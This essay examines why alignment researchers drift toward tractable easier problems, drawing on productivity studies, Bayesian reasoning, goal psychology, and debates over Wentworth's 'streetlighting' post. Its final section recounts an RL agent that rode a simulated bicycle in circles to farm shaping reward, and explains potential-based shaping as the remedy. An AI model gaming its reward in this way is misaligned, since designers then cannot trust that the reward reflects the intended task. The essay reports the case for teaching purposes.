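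There is some evidence that the belief was partly right. The blogger TFD reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) and estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. The developers may have had some idea where AI would help most. However, TFD chose the one-hour threshold because it gave a larger difference, and didn't estimate the uncertainty.

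METR has since tried giving everyone the same task, so that people can't choose what to submit. In its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using the newer model Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compared only these two models, so it can't show how much time either saves over working without AI.

People's estimates of how much AI helps them have risen much faster than any gain METR has measured. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. The answers can differ because people use AI for unimportant tasks that it speeds up, such as building an interactive dashboard for data they could have read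 in a table. Someone who judges her progress by speed will count the dashboard as a large gain.

METR had reasons to doubt even the lower figures. It examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR tentatively attributed this to their knowing about the 2025 trial and adjusting their estimates towards the truth, though they might also have overcorrected.

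Anthropic staff guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR spent more than two months examining the company's internal data and called these polls very weak evidence. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The two numbers needn't match, because METR's estimate measures progress across the whole company and the polls asked about individual speed. METR also cautioned that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check and might overstate the real improvement. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

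In its report on the survey, METR said it knew of only one study, the 2025 trial, that had compared perceived and measured gains in the same people. Developers who feel faster today may well be faster, but it is unknown how far off their estimates are with current tools.

### How much a win should change her mind

A feeling of progress can mislead a researcher even when the result behind it is real, because a real result may be weak evidence. The strength of evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. In the magic trick study, students reported an Aha for 160 of their 414 right answers (39%) and 121 of their 557 wrong ones (22%). As evidence that an answer was right, an Aha therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

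Bayes' rule shows how to use this number:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 20% chance is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

The researcher with her two models can apply the rule to her first win, using invented numbers. Suppose that before January she thought there was a 20% chance that her line of work was advancing the target problem. If it is, she has a 90% chance of a good result on the easier problem. How much the win should change her 20% estimate then depends on how likely a good result would be if her work were not advancing the target.

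Suppose the easier problem is so tractable that she would have an 80% chance of a win even if her project didn't advance the target. Imagine 100 research projects like hers, of which 20 advance the target. Eighteen of those 20 produce a win, as do 64 of the other 80. Only 18 of the 82 projects with a win, or 22%, advance the target, so her win raises her estimate by just two percentage points.

Now suppose a win is only 30% likely when the work isn't advancing the target. The same 18 useful projects succeed, but only 24 of the others do, so 18 of the 42 successful projects, or 43%, are advancing the target.

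| | Wins are likely anyway | Wins are unlikely otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a win if the work advances the target | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of a win if it doesn't | 80% | 30% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.125 | 3 |
| Chance that the work advances the target, before the win | 20% | 20% |
| The same chance, after the win | 22% | 43% |

Her score could be the same in both cases. So could her mood, since people's feelings of progress depend on how fast they are closing the gap they are monitoring. She can't tell from either which column she is in. She has to estimate how often work that contributes nothing to the target would also have succeeded, and she probably chose the easier problem because success on it was likely. Even in the favourable case, her work probably isn't advancing the target.

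By summer she has six wins. She can apply the rule once for each win only if the wins are independent, meaning that once she knows whether her work advances the target, one win doesn't make another more likely. If they are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 3, her odds go from 0.25 to about 182, a chance of more than 99%.

Her wins aren't independent, because she got them with the same two models, much of the same code and similar questions. If she succeeded in January because these models are easy to improve, she will probably succeed in February for the same reason, whether or not the work advances the target. Suppose that after the first win, a second is 95% likely if the work advances the target and 90% likely if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio for the second win is then only about 1.06, and her estimate goes from 43% to 44%. If the same ratio held for each of the other four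 wins, she would reach about 50% after all six. The ratio would probably fall closer to 1 as she grew more certain that the next experiment would work.

Her colleagues' enthusiasm isn't much additional evidence either if they are reacting to the same six scores. A success with a different pair of models would be stronger evidence than a seventh success with this pair, because whatever made this pair easy to improve might be missing from the new one.

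## What a success does to the choice of the next task

After six wins, the researcher with her two models has to choose her next experiment. Another change to the training would probably raise the score again. She could instead take away the answer key and look for another way to tell whether the stronger model is improving. That would bring her closer to the target problem, but she might have no results for a year. Her six wins give her little evidence about which experiment would help more, but they may still influence her choice.

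### When success becomes an excuse

In Carver and Scheier's theory, people who are ahead of the pace they expected ease off. Fishbach and Dhar (2005), in *Goals as Excuses or Guides*, studied what people do after a success when they also have other goals. They proposed that people can interpret the same success in two ways. If they see it as progress, they feel that the goal needs less attention for now and turn to something else. If they see it as a sign of commitment, meaning that the goal matters to them, they keep working toward it.

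To test this, they had 50 students imagine studying hard all day. Half rated how committed they would feel to their academic work, and half rated how much progress they would feel they had made. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to go out with friends that night. The students also answered similar questions about saving money and staying healthy. On average, they rated their likelihood of acting against the goal at 4.73 out of 7 after thinking about progress and 3.97 after thinking about commitment, although they had imagined the same hard work.

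Another of Fishbach and Dhar's experiments suggests that the feeling of progress matters more than the amount. Forty students wrote down how long they had spent on course work in the past day, on a form that showed a crossed-out answer, apparently from somebody else. Fishbach and Dhar had made up this answer, which was either 30 minutes or five hours. Students who saw 30 minutes felt they were making more progress than those who saw five hours, and they were more interested in going out, watching television and having fun. Both groups had worked for about three hours, and the time a student had spent did not predict how much she wanted to do something else. By the same logic, a researcher whose colleagues have had a poor year could feel that she has earned a rest from the hard part of her problem.

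In a third experiment, 45 women who wanted to lose weight made a real choice between an apple and a chocolate bar as a parting gift. They first coloured in an arrow to show how far they were from their ideal weight. The end of the arrow stood for 5 pounds on some forms and 25 on others, so four pounds filled most of the 5-pound arrow but little of the 25-pound one. The 25-pound arrow made the remaining distance look short, and 85% of the women who had it took the chocolate, compared with 58% of the others. Fishbach and Dhar acknowledged that it might have weakened the women's commitment to losing weight as well as making them feel further along.

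People also seem to take credit for progress they haven't made yet. Fishbach and Dhar questioned 52 students entering or leaving a university gym. Those entering expected more benefit from their workout than those leaving thought they had gained, and they were also more interested in a fatty dinner that night. Tiredness can't explain their greater interest because they hadn't exercised yet, though exercise may have changed the appetites of those leaving. A researcher who plans to remove the answer key next year might likewise feel freer to run one more easy experiment now.

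These studies were small, and some of the results reached significance only on one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in one direction and are easier to pass. Three of the four studies recorded what people said they wanted or would do. The choices also differ from hers, because a chocolate bar works against a diet, whereas both of her possible experiments are alignment research and she could sincerely describe either as work on the target. The studies make it plausible that a sense of progress makes people less likely to stick to a goal, but they can't show how strong the effect would be over years of research.

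### Subgoals and the larger goal

Fishbach and Dhar suspected that dividing a goal into subgoals could make this worse, because progress on something concrete is easier to see. In 2006, they and Ying Zhang found that the effect depended on what people focused on. When people focused on a subgoal they had achieved, they treated other steps towards the overall goal as substitutes for it and became less likely to take them. When they focused on the overall goal, the same success reminded them of their commitment, and they treated the other steps as complements and became more likely to take them.

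A man who has just been to the gym may feel that he can skip the salad if he is thinking about his workout, but if he is thinking about his health, the workout is a reason to order it. A researcher working on an easier problem looks at her score on it every day. If she responds like the man thinking about his workout, each rise in the score will make the rest of the target problem feel a little less pressing, unless she keeps that problem in mind.

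The larger goal may not be enough by itself, though. In *Making New Year's Resolutions that Stick*, a study of 256 people, those who focused on both a broad goal and a specific one put more effort into their resolutions than those who focused on the broad goal alone. The study detected no other difference between the groups. Someone who thought only about aligning smarter-than-human systems might also find it hard to get started.

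In *Resting on Laurels* (2008), On Amir and Dan Ariely studied progress markers, which are signs at set points that show people how far they have come. They reported that markers helped people perform better when they were unsure how far they had to go, because the markers reduced that uncertainty. When people already knew the distance, markers could make them complacent, draw their motivation away from the end goal and worsen their performance.

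This may not help alignment researchers, even though nobody knows how far away their goal is. The researcher's score only measures the distance left on the easier problem, which she already knew fairly well, so she could become complacent without getting the benefit.

Most of this research looked at single decisions in laboratories, as Aneesh Rai, Marissa Sharif and colleagues pointed out in *A Field Experiment on Subgoal Framing to Boost Volunteering*. They followed volunteers over a longer period. Some had a goal of 200 hours a year, while others had a roughly equivalent goal of four hours every week or eight hours every two weeks. Breaking the goal down had a meaningful and lasting effect on volunteering, according to the University of Maryland's *The Secret to Accomplishing Big Goals*.

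This is better evidence about sustained work than a choice of snack, and it favours subgoals. However, every hour a volunteer gave counted towards the 200 hours, and the researcher can't assume that every win counts towards her goal.

The stage of the work may matter too. Szu-chi Huang and colleagues found that subgoals help most at the beginning, when people need reassurance that they can reach the goal. Later, Huang told Stanford Graduate School of Business, people have to focus on the final goal to avoid coasting and getting distracted. The researcher can't easily follow this advice because she is near the end of her easier problem but may be at the very beginning of the target problem.

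### Why a problem that never improves loses attention

Success can also keep people on the same task. Many researchers who study curiosity think people are drawn to activities they are getting better at. They call the rate of improvement "learning progress". In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) tested whether it guides what people choose to work on.

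In one study of how people choose tasks, 382 people played an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, a player picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and found out at once whether the guess was right. In three of the families, the monsters' appearance predicted the food, by rules that ranged from simple to fairly complicated. In the fourth, the food was random, so nobody could learn to predict it. After 15 compulsory turns with each family, players had 250 turns to use as they liked. About half were told to learn as much as possible about every family for a test at the end. The others could do whatever they wanted.

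Ten and colleagues calculated a player's learning progress with a family by comparing her success rates in the earlier and later parts of her last 15 guesses with it. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. A player who guesses blindly gets about half the answers right.

| State of the problem | Right in the earlier part | Right in the later part | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 95% | 95% | 0 points |
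| Being learned | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| Impossible to learn | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Possible, but nobody has found the key idea | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

They then looked for the rule that best predicted each player's choices. The best one combined two things:

attraction of a family = a × recent success rate + b × learning progress

The weights a and b differ from player to player. A player with a positive a prefers families she is already good at, and one with a negative a prefers hard ones. A player with a positive b prefers families where her success rate is changing. This rule fitted more than 70% of players better than a rule that used only the success rate or only learning progress.

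Neither term measures how much a problem matters. If b is large and a is close to zero, a problem that yields no improvement has almost no appeal, even if it is the most important one. Someone who chooses by this rule will spend her time on whatever is improving, even if she never decided that the other problem was unimportant.

The players as a whole did not simply avoid the impossible family, however.

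| Family | Share of turns, players told to learn | Share of turns, players free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest rule | 21% | 33% |
| Simple rule with a distraction | 19% | 21% |
| Hardest learnable rule | 23% | 22% |
| Random | 37% | 23% |

If players had chosen at random, each family would have received 25% of the turns. Players told to learn gave far more than that to the random family, which nobody could learn. Many of them seem to have sought out whatever they were worst at, and that was always the random family. An explicit goal can therefore keep people working on a problem without any sign of progress, which suggests that a researcher determined to solve the target problem could do the same for a long time.

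Only the players who relied mainly on learning progress tended to avoid the random family. About 64% of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of the players who mainly sought out difficulty. Ten and colleagues identified the two groups from the players' choices in the game, so some other difference between the groups could explain part of the gap.

Other experiments support the basic finding. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues used a different task and found that people stayed longer in an environment when they were making more learning progress there, and that their expectations of progress affected where they went next. Researchers still disagree about how to calculate learning progress. *The Curious U*, a review of theories of curiosity, notes that the learning progress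 theory doesn't specify a single mechanism. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue for ignoring the direction of a change in performance, which would make a sudden drop as interesting as a rise. By their formula, a researcher whose method began to fail under a new condition should want to look at that condition more closely.

Ten and colleagues thought that learning progress might be an even more useful guide in real scientific work, where many problems are too hard or impossible, because it would keep people from wasting years on them. That is a good argument when the problem really is hopeless, as the random family was. But the last two rows of the invented example are identical, so you can't use learning progress to tell a hopeless problem from one that needs a new idea. In Metcalfe and Wiebe's experiments, people working on insight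 problems felt hardly any closer to the answer until they found it. Someone guided only by her recent progress might have given up on such a problem just before solving it.

The length of the window for judging progress also matters. A turn in the game takes seconds, and 15 guesses were enough to reveal whether a player was improving. If a line of research needs two years of groundwork before it produces a measurable gain, a researcher who reviews her progress every month will see none for 23 months, while the experiments with her two models will show some progress in most months. The players were also paid a dollar for less than an hour and had no careers or colleagues to consider, so the experiment is weak evidence of how long a scientist would persist.

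Ten's players kept practising tasks they were improving at, whereas Fishbach and Dhar's students turned to something else after they felt they had made progress. Both could happen to the same person, because the players were choosing which task to practise and the students were weighing one goal against others. The researcher may keep adjusting the training of her two models because the score keeps rising, and also feel that she can put off working out what to do without an answer key.

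### Choosing easy tasks under pressure

People may also choose a task because they can finish it. According to Fast Company, Maryam Kouchaki, Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino began studying this after noticing that they themselves put off hard jobs, such as writing a paper, and did easy ones, such as preparing a routine class. They worked with Diwas KC, who studies hospital operations, on data from an emergency department, where doctors choose their next patient from a shared queue.

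KC, Staats and colleagues (2017), in *Task Selection and Workload*, studied two years of records from one large city hospital, covering more than 90,000 patient encounters. They used the records to work out how busy the department was and which patients were waiting each time a doctor chose one. Doctors became more likely to choose easier patients when the workload rose, a tendency KC and colleagues called task completion bias.

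Choosing easier patients made doctors more productive in the short term and kept the time they took per patient steadier during busy periods. Over the longer term, the doctors who did this most were slower and brought in less revenue. KC and colleagues thought these doctors might have learned less because they had treated fewer difficult cases. But nobody assigned doctors to take easy or hard patients, so doctors who were slower for other reasons may also have preferred easy cases.

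The hospital records show what doctors chose but not why, so KC and colleagues relied on laboratory studies to explain the choices. People in those studies also turned to easier tasks when their workload was heavier. KC and colleagues concluded that finishing a task makes people feel good, and that this feeling draws them to tasks they can finish. These findings come from a working paper. KC, Staats and colleagues (2020) later published a revised version in a journal and dropped "long-term" from the title's claim that easy tasks hurt performance.

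KC and colleagues cite similar findings from other settings. In a study by Maria Ibañez, Staats and others, radiologists who could reorder the scans in their queue often moved to the quickest scan, or to one like the scan they had just finished, and the reordering slowed them down. Research on debt by Moty Amar and colleagues found that people may pay off a small debt with a low interest rate before a large one with a higher rate, because they can close the small one completely.

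The emergency department is closer to research than a game or a gym, because professionals were making real decisions over two years. But its tasks are smaller, and a doctor finishes with most patients within a shift. A patient whom one doctor passes over also stays in the queue until someone treats them, whereas a hard research problem can go untouched indefinitely without anyone noticing.

Pressure is common in research too. If the researcher has a conference deadline in six weeks, she has time to run her method on another set of questions, but not to work out how to supervise a model without an answer key. Running the method again is a reasonable choice for that deadline. If she makes the same choice at every deadline, she will become very good at improving these two models but get no practice at working without the answers, and the harder experiment will look even less attractive.

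## How easier problems come to occupy alignment researchers

Funders and colleagues also affect what the researcher with her two models works on. Funders decide whether to renew her grant, and the colleagues who might have pushed her towards a harder experiment decide whether to stay in the field. Decisions like these could leave most of a field working on easier problems even if nobody meant to avoid the hard ones.

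In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) claims that most alignment researchers already work on easier problems instead of the hard ones. He compares them to the drunk man in the old joke behind the word "streetlighting", who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Wentworth offers two explanations. People who try the hard problems tend to leave the field, and many of those who stay turn away from the hard parts.

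### Who stays in the field

Wentworth illustrates the first explanation, his selection model, with two imaginary newcomers who each have a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer themselves. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical work on AI governance. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. He soon has some small, tangible results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on, and funders keep paying him.

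Easier problems can come to occupy a researcher like Bob without anyone being foolish or dishonest. Funders can't easily measure how much his work reduces the danger from AI, but both they and Bob can see that he has produced something.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 50 researchers start on a harder problem and 50 on an easier one. Each year, 40% of those on the harder problem and 90% of those on the easier one continue, and the rest leave the field.

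| Years since the start | On the harder problem | On the easier problem | Share on the easier problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 20 | 45 | 69% |
| 2 | 8 | 41 | 84% |
| 3 | 3 | 36 | 92% |

After three years, 92% of the remaining researchers work on the easier problem, although nobody moved to it from the harder one or decided that the harder one mattered less. The mix depends only on the starting numbers and the ratio of the two continuation rates:

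easier ÷ harder after t years = easier ÷ harder at the start × (0.9 ÷ 0.4)^t

The ratio of the two rates is 2.25, and 2.25 cubed is about 11, so about 11 people work on the easier problem for each one on the harder problem. If the rates were 20% and 45%, the field would shrink much faster but end up with the same mix.

Recruiting more people doesn't solve this. If 50 newcomers join each group every year and the continuation rates stay the same, the group on the harder problem levels off at about 83 people and the group on the easier problem at about 500. More people then work on the harder problem than at the start, but 86% of the field works on the easier one.

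Selection could also make a field look more confident than it should be. If people continue only when they feel they are making progress, a survey of the field will mostly reach people who feel that way, because the 30 people who gave up on the harder problem in the first year will have left. The researcher with her two models may find that nearly everyone around her thinks the work is going well, partly because people who felt otherwise are gone.

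Wentworth acknowledged that under this model the easy problems could still be the right ones to work on. If nobody could have made headway on the harder problem, the 47 people who left it were right to go, and the table would look the same. The selection model can explain why a field concentrates on easier problems, but it can't establish whether that is a mistake.

People also leave for reasons that don't fit Alice's story. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer, for *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that he quit his AI safety job because there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. He thinks current methods will be enough, which other researchers dispute. Departures like his take optimists out of the field, so departures don't always make the remaining researchers more confident.

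Organisations can select ideas as well as people. Wentworth imagines the head of an AI company who wants to be the first to build advanced AI and needs a safety strategy. One safety thinker tells him that alignment is very hard and racing is incompatible with it. Another has a theory that, on a generous reading, sometimes permits racing. The company adopts the second theory, and the version that spreads among its staff is even more favourable to racing than the original. This can happen whether the company's head wants political cover or is sincerely worried but bad at noticing his own bias.

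### Turning away from the hard part

Wentworth uses a "flinching away" model to explain why newcomers drift towards easier work before anyone has had time to leave, which selection doesn't explain. His example is Carol, who also begins with eliciting latent knowledge.

Carol realises that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. For example, if a system guarding a vault can make the cameras show a full vault after a robbery, the people watching won't know that anything has gone wrong. They can't fix the problem by trial and error, check whether a solution works, or train the system on its mistakes. Carol briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors. In Wentworth's view, this is the first time she has thought about the real problem.

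A researcher who tries to work on a harder problem sees within seconds that she has no idea where to start, and she goes back to something easier by reflex. Afterwards, she might justify this by adding a simplifying assumption and saying that the problem is impossible without it. She might also say that an easier version will still bring useful partial progress, or that her work is meant for near-term AI systems, which can then help with the harder problem. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't consider why she is working on the easier problem at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

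The researcher with two models has been putting off the experiment that has no answer key. She could give any of Carol's reasons for the delay, and it might be true.

The flinching model is hard to test by talking to people, because someone who thought carefully about the hard part and chose an easier problem for good reasons would give the same explanations as Carol. Carol turned away first and found her reasons later, but other people usually can't see that order. Wentworth adds that anyone argued out of one justification will soon find another. This may be true of some people, but it also makes a researcher with several good answers look worse than a researcher with one.

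Wentworth's best evidence is a workshop where people tried to plan complete solutions to levels of *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players change the rules by moving words around. He reports that participants very reliably added an assumption and insisted that the level was impossible without it. The game's designer made every level solvable, so those participants were wrong. Wentworth gives no figures, and nobody knows whether alignment problems have solutions too.

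### Whether working on easier problems is a mistake

Wentworth published his post on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work. In the site's annual review, where readers score posts, one reviewer gave it −4 points and argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensibly choosing problems that people can make progress on.

Invented numbers can again illustrate this objection. Suppose solving the harder problem would be worth 100 units, and a year of work has a 0.5% chance of solving it. The year is worth 0.5 units on average. If success on the easier problem is worth 2 units and has a 60% chance, a year on it is worth 1.2 units, so the easier problem is the better choice. If that success is worth only 0.2 units, the year is worth 0.12 units, and the harder problem is the better choice. A high chance of success is a good reason to work on a problem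 only if success would help enough with the target.

Wentworth thinks Bob's work contributes nothing to any likely bottleneck in alignment. He assumed this in the post without arguing for it, explaining that answering every researcher's defence of their own work would take hundreds of pages. He linked to earlier essays instead, but the critical reviewer thought these did not adequately explain his view.

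Even his choice of examples is open to dispute. Debate is Bob's easy problem, but some researchers don't accept that the known theoretical objections rule out debate or eliciting latent knowledge. Richard Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, a critical history of the field, calls debate the only approach to overseeing more capable AI with substantive theoretical results, though he hasn't seen a significant insight come from it. If experienced people can't agree on which problems are easy, a count of the researchers working on them depends on the judgment of whoever does the counting.

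Another objection is that Wentworth holds alignment to an unusually high standard. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, pointed out in the comments that most work in many fields is poor, often predictably so, and that a few people do good work anyway. Gao had some sympathy for the charge of streetlighting but didn't think it showed that the whole field was misdirected. He compared the charge to the old complaint that neural networks learned only the surface of language and so were no progress towards real intelligence. That complaint became harder to defend as the networks improved.

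Wentworth answered that he worried less about the amount of poor work than about its popularity, because the alignment work that attracts the most followers avoids the hard problems. Gao replied that popularity had been a poor guide in AI too, and that several of the papers most important to the rise of language models drew little attention when they came out. They eventually agreed that interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, might be on a useful path, though Wentworth thought it would need about ten times as long as the field seems to have.

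One commenter who largely shared Wentworth's view thought the field would eventually solve the real problems by working wherever it could get results, but he expected this to take far too long. A researcher who expects to have fifty years could therefore accept most of Wentworth's description and still be content to work on the easier problem.

Some of the factual claims are also in doubt. Wentworth blames recruitment through student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. He thinks these clubs bring in fairly typical science and engineering students who lack the technical background to find a way to approach the hard problems, and he would prefer people at about the level of a physics postdoc. The critical reviewer said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of participants in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.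 The reviewer also noted that the field, including many approaches in agent foundations (the mathematical study of how agents reason and pursue goals), is growing every year. This growth doesn't refute the selection model, because in the example with yearly recruitment, the group on the harder problem grows by two thirds while its share of the field falls from 50% to 14%.

Wentworth's speculation about motives annoyed people most, though he had apologised in advance for being unfair to the researchers he described. Another reviewer of the post called this kind of argument "armchair psychologizing" and saw little insight in the advice to recruit smarter people. The selection model survives this criticism fairly well because it works even if everyone is honest and clear-headed. The flinching model depends on claims about what goes through other people's minds in a few seconds. One commenter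 doubted that flinching happens much, since people in the field often win respect by pointing out new difficulties.

### How arguments from marginal impact protect a project

Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, gave Wentworth's post a more favourable review. He found the flinching model and the criticism of recruitment insightful and awarded the post +4 points. He didn't give it the top score of +9 because he thinks people can do excellent alignment work by following well-developed curiosity and research taste, without trying to solve the whole problem directly. He would prefer a field that aims at deep scientific understanding.

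That is a real alternative to thinking about the hard part until there is progress. It is also risky, because people tend to be more curious about whatever they are getting better at, and the researcher is getting better at improving her two models.

In his retrospective, Ngo suggests that alignment researchers came to justify their choice of problem by its marginal impact, meaning the difference one more project would make given what everyone else is doing. He says such an argument is easy to find for a given line of research because the future could go in many ways, and a researcher can concentrate on the scenarios in which her work helps. Outside incentives, or just a strong wish to have an impact, can influence which scenarios she picks.

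Ngo's main example concerns overhangs, which are stocks of unused resources, such as computing power, that could allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities once somebody used them. Some people who worried about AI argued for faster progress now, so that a smaller overhang would build up and later progress would be slower. Ngo objects that people picked whichever input they wanted to speed up and assumed that something else would hold progress back. One person could defend faster algorithmic progress because chips were scarce, while another defended more investment because algorithms were immature. If enough people reason this way, they end up speeding up every input between them.

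Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. According to Ngo, three leading researchers justified work on it as a first step towards methods for overseeing AI systems whose work people can't check. The first step succeeded and became a standard part of building chatbots, but he thinks the next step largely never came. It had been plausible that solving the easier problem would lead to work on the harder one, but its success didn't force anyone to continue.

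When Wentworth explains to researchers why their approach won't be enough to solve alignment, they usually reply that it could still be a useful part of a larger solution. He thinks this claim is harder to support than it sounds, because the part has to fit a design that nobody has worked out yet.

The existence of a marginal case for a project is weak evidence that the project helps with the target. Suppose researchers could make such a case for every project that helps and for 95% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio would then be about 1.05, so learning that a case exists should hardly change anyone's mind. Marginal reasoning can still be sound. In a field where 92% of people work on the easier problem, an honest marginal argument might well favour the harder one, where an extra person would be a large addition. But people who already have results on the easier problem have less reason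 to look for that argument.

Ngo compares many marginal arguments to an investor's promise to ride a stock market bubble and sell just before it bursts. Both depend on predicting other people whose decisions are linked to one's own. He advises people to choose as if they were also choosing for many others, which would favour directions that reward deep investigation over shallower ones that seem helpful only at the margin. A researcher could ask whether she would want fifty more people doing the same work. If she would want only two or three, she should check how many are already doing it.

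Ngo's history is a participant's account, and much of it concerns other people's motives. He deliberately gives people's stated reasons less weight than is usual on LessWrong, and he withdrew one of his criticisms after publication when he saw further evidence. He admits that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. His warning about marginal arguments doesn't depend on getting each person's motives right, since a sincere researcher can also find a scenario in which her work matters.

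### Evidence for the selection model and how to test it

Most of the evidence on how many researchers are streetlighting comes from personal impressions, which conflict. One commenter on Wentworth's post had met between 100 and 200 people working mainly on AI safety and thought the vast majority did what was tractable and comfortable. Another thought about 90% of the alignment researchers he knew were doing work that looked useful for the big problem. Both could be right about the people they knew, since the second was talking mostly about a few established organisations and said training programmes might be very different.

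A reply to Ngo gives a more specific example. Its author belongs to ACS, a research group that in early 2023 discussed several ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them space to write down intermediate steps. The group thought these ideas would mainly make AI more capable, so it wrote nothing about them and worked instead on a theory of agents made up of other agents. It then had trouble keeping people and getting funding. The author believes the group would have grown and become better known if it had pursued the language model ideas.

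The selection model predicts this outcome, but this is a single case, and nobody can observe how the group would have developed otherwise. Funders may also have had good reasons to doubt the theory. The author thinks the beliefs of people in this position gradually shift until the rewarded choice looks acceptable or even helpful, which would make the change hard for them to notice. He doesn't think they knowingly give up what matters for money or status.

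Neither Wentworth nor his reviewers gave figures on who leaves alignment research and why, but training programmes and funders could collect them. They already know what each newcomer plans to work on, so they could follow a group for three years and record who stayed, who changed problems, who left, and the reasons people gave at the time. Researchers with different views would have to rate how hard each project was, and how much a success would help with the target, before any results came in. If they rated the projects afterwards, they might call a problem easy because somebody had made progress on it, which would make the selection model true by definition.

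If the selection model is right, people will leave the harder problems at a higher rate, and funders will favour projects with early results over others that the raters judged equally useful. If flinching matters more, many people will stay in the field but move to easier problems. You can't tell these apart from the final mix of problems alone. Suppose that in the earlier example, half of the people who give up on the harder problem each year switch to the easier one instead of leaving. After three years, 95% of the field works on the easier problem, compared with 92% when everyone who gave up left, but the field has about 60 people instead of 40.

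Researchers could test flinching more directly with puzzles that have known solutions. They could ask people to write down their plans and reasons every few minutes, much as Metcalfe asked for warmth ratings, and see whether people give reasons for avoiding the hard part before they drop it or only afterwards.

A funder could also run an experiment with promising applicants who want to work on hard problems. It would guarantee a random half of them three years' salary regardless of output, while the others applied for renewal as usual. If many more of the guaranteed group were still working on their original problems after three years, the usual funding process would be driving people away from those problems. If some of that group had also begun to make progress after a year or two without results, the field would have been losing people it needed.

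## Choosing milestones that track the original problem

A funder who guarantees a researcher's salary for three years will still want to know how the work is going. Funders usually find out by setting milestones, which are intermediate results that people agree in advance to treat as signs of progress. The researcher with her two models could promise to raise her score on four new sets of questions and keep that promise without getting any closer to her target problem. Computer scientists have the same difficulty when they train programs with rewards, and they have worked out which rewards for intermediate steps are safe.

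### The bicycle that went in circles

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, the agent may almost never earn it and so have little to learn from. Designers often add smaller rewards for steps in the right direction, a practice called reward shaping.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. According to their account, quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), the agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned a reward for the half of each lap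 when it was heading towards the goal and received no penalty for the other half.

Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) describe a related risk with the same task. If the agent is rewarded for staying upright, those rewards can add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal, especially if turning towards the goal might make it fall. Designers can try to balance the two rewards, but this is tricky in practice.

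### When an extra reward is safe

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids the problem:

extra reward = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the agent's situation, or state, before a step, and s′ is its state afterwards. The designer chooses Φ (phi), a score for how promising a state is. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less, unless γ is 1. Ng and colleagues proved that an extra reward of this form never changes which policy, or rule for what to do in each state, is best. They called it potential-based, by analogy with potential energy in physics, which depends on where an object is and not on how it got there.

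An example with γ = 1 and invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose a researcher has a new idea (state A), gets a promising first result (B), and then publishes a method that seems to work (C). The method fails on new questions, so she goes back to A with another idea. One funder gives her 3 points for each win and takes none back when the method fails. Another uses potential-based rewards, with Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 3 and Φ(C) = 6.

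| Step | Fixed bonus for each win | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | +3 | 3 − 0 = +3 |
| B to C | +3 | 6 − 3 = +3 |
| C back to A | 0 | 0 − 6 = −6 |
| Whole loop | +6 | 0 |

The fixed bonus gives her 6 points per loop. If we subtract one point for the effort of each step, she still gains 3 points per loop, and after 34 loops she has earned more than a 100-point prize for solving the whole problem. With potential-based rewards, she loses 3 points per loop, as she would with no extra rewards.

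The potential-based rewards cancel on any loop because she gains a state's Φ when she arrives and loses it when she leaves. For the same reason, every route between the same two states earns the same total extra reward, so that reward can't make a worse route look better. The example assumes that she learned nothing from the failure. If she did learn something, she would be in a more promising state than A, and Φ should be higher there.

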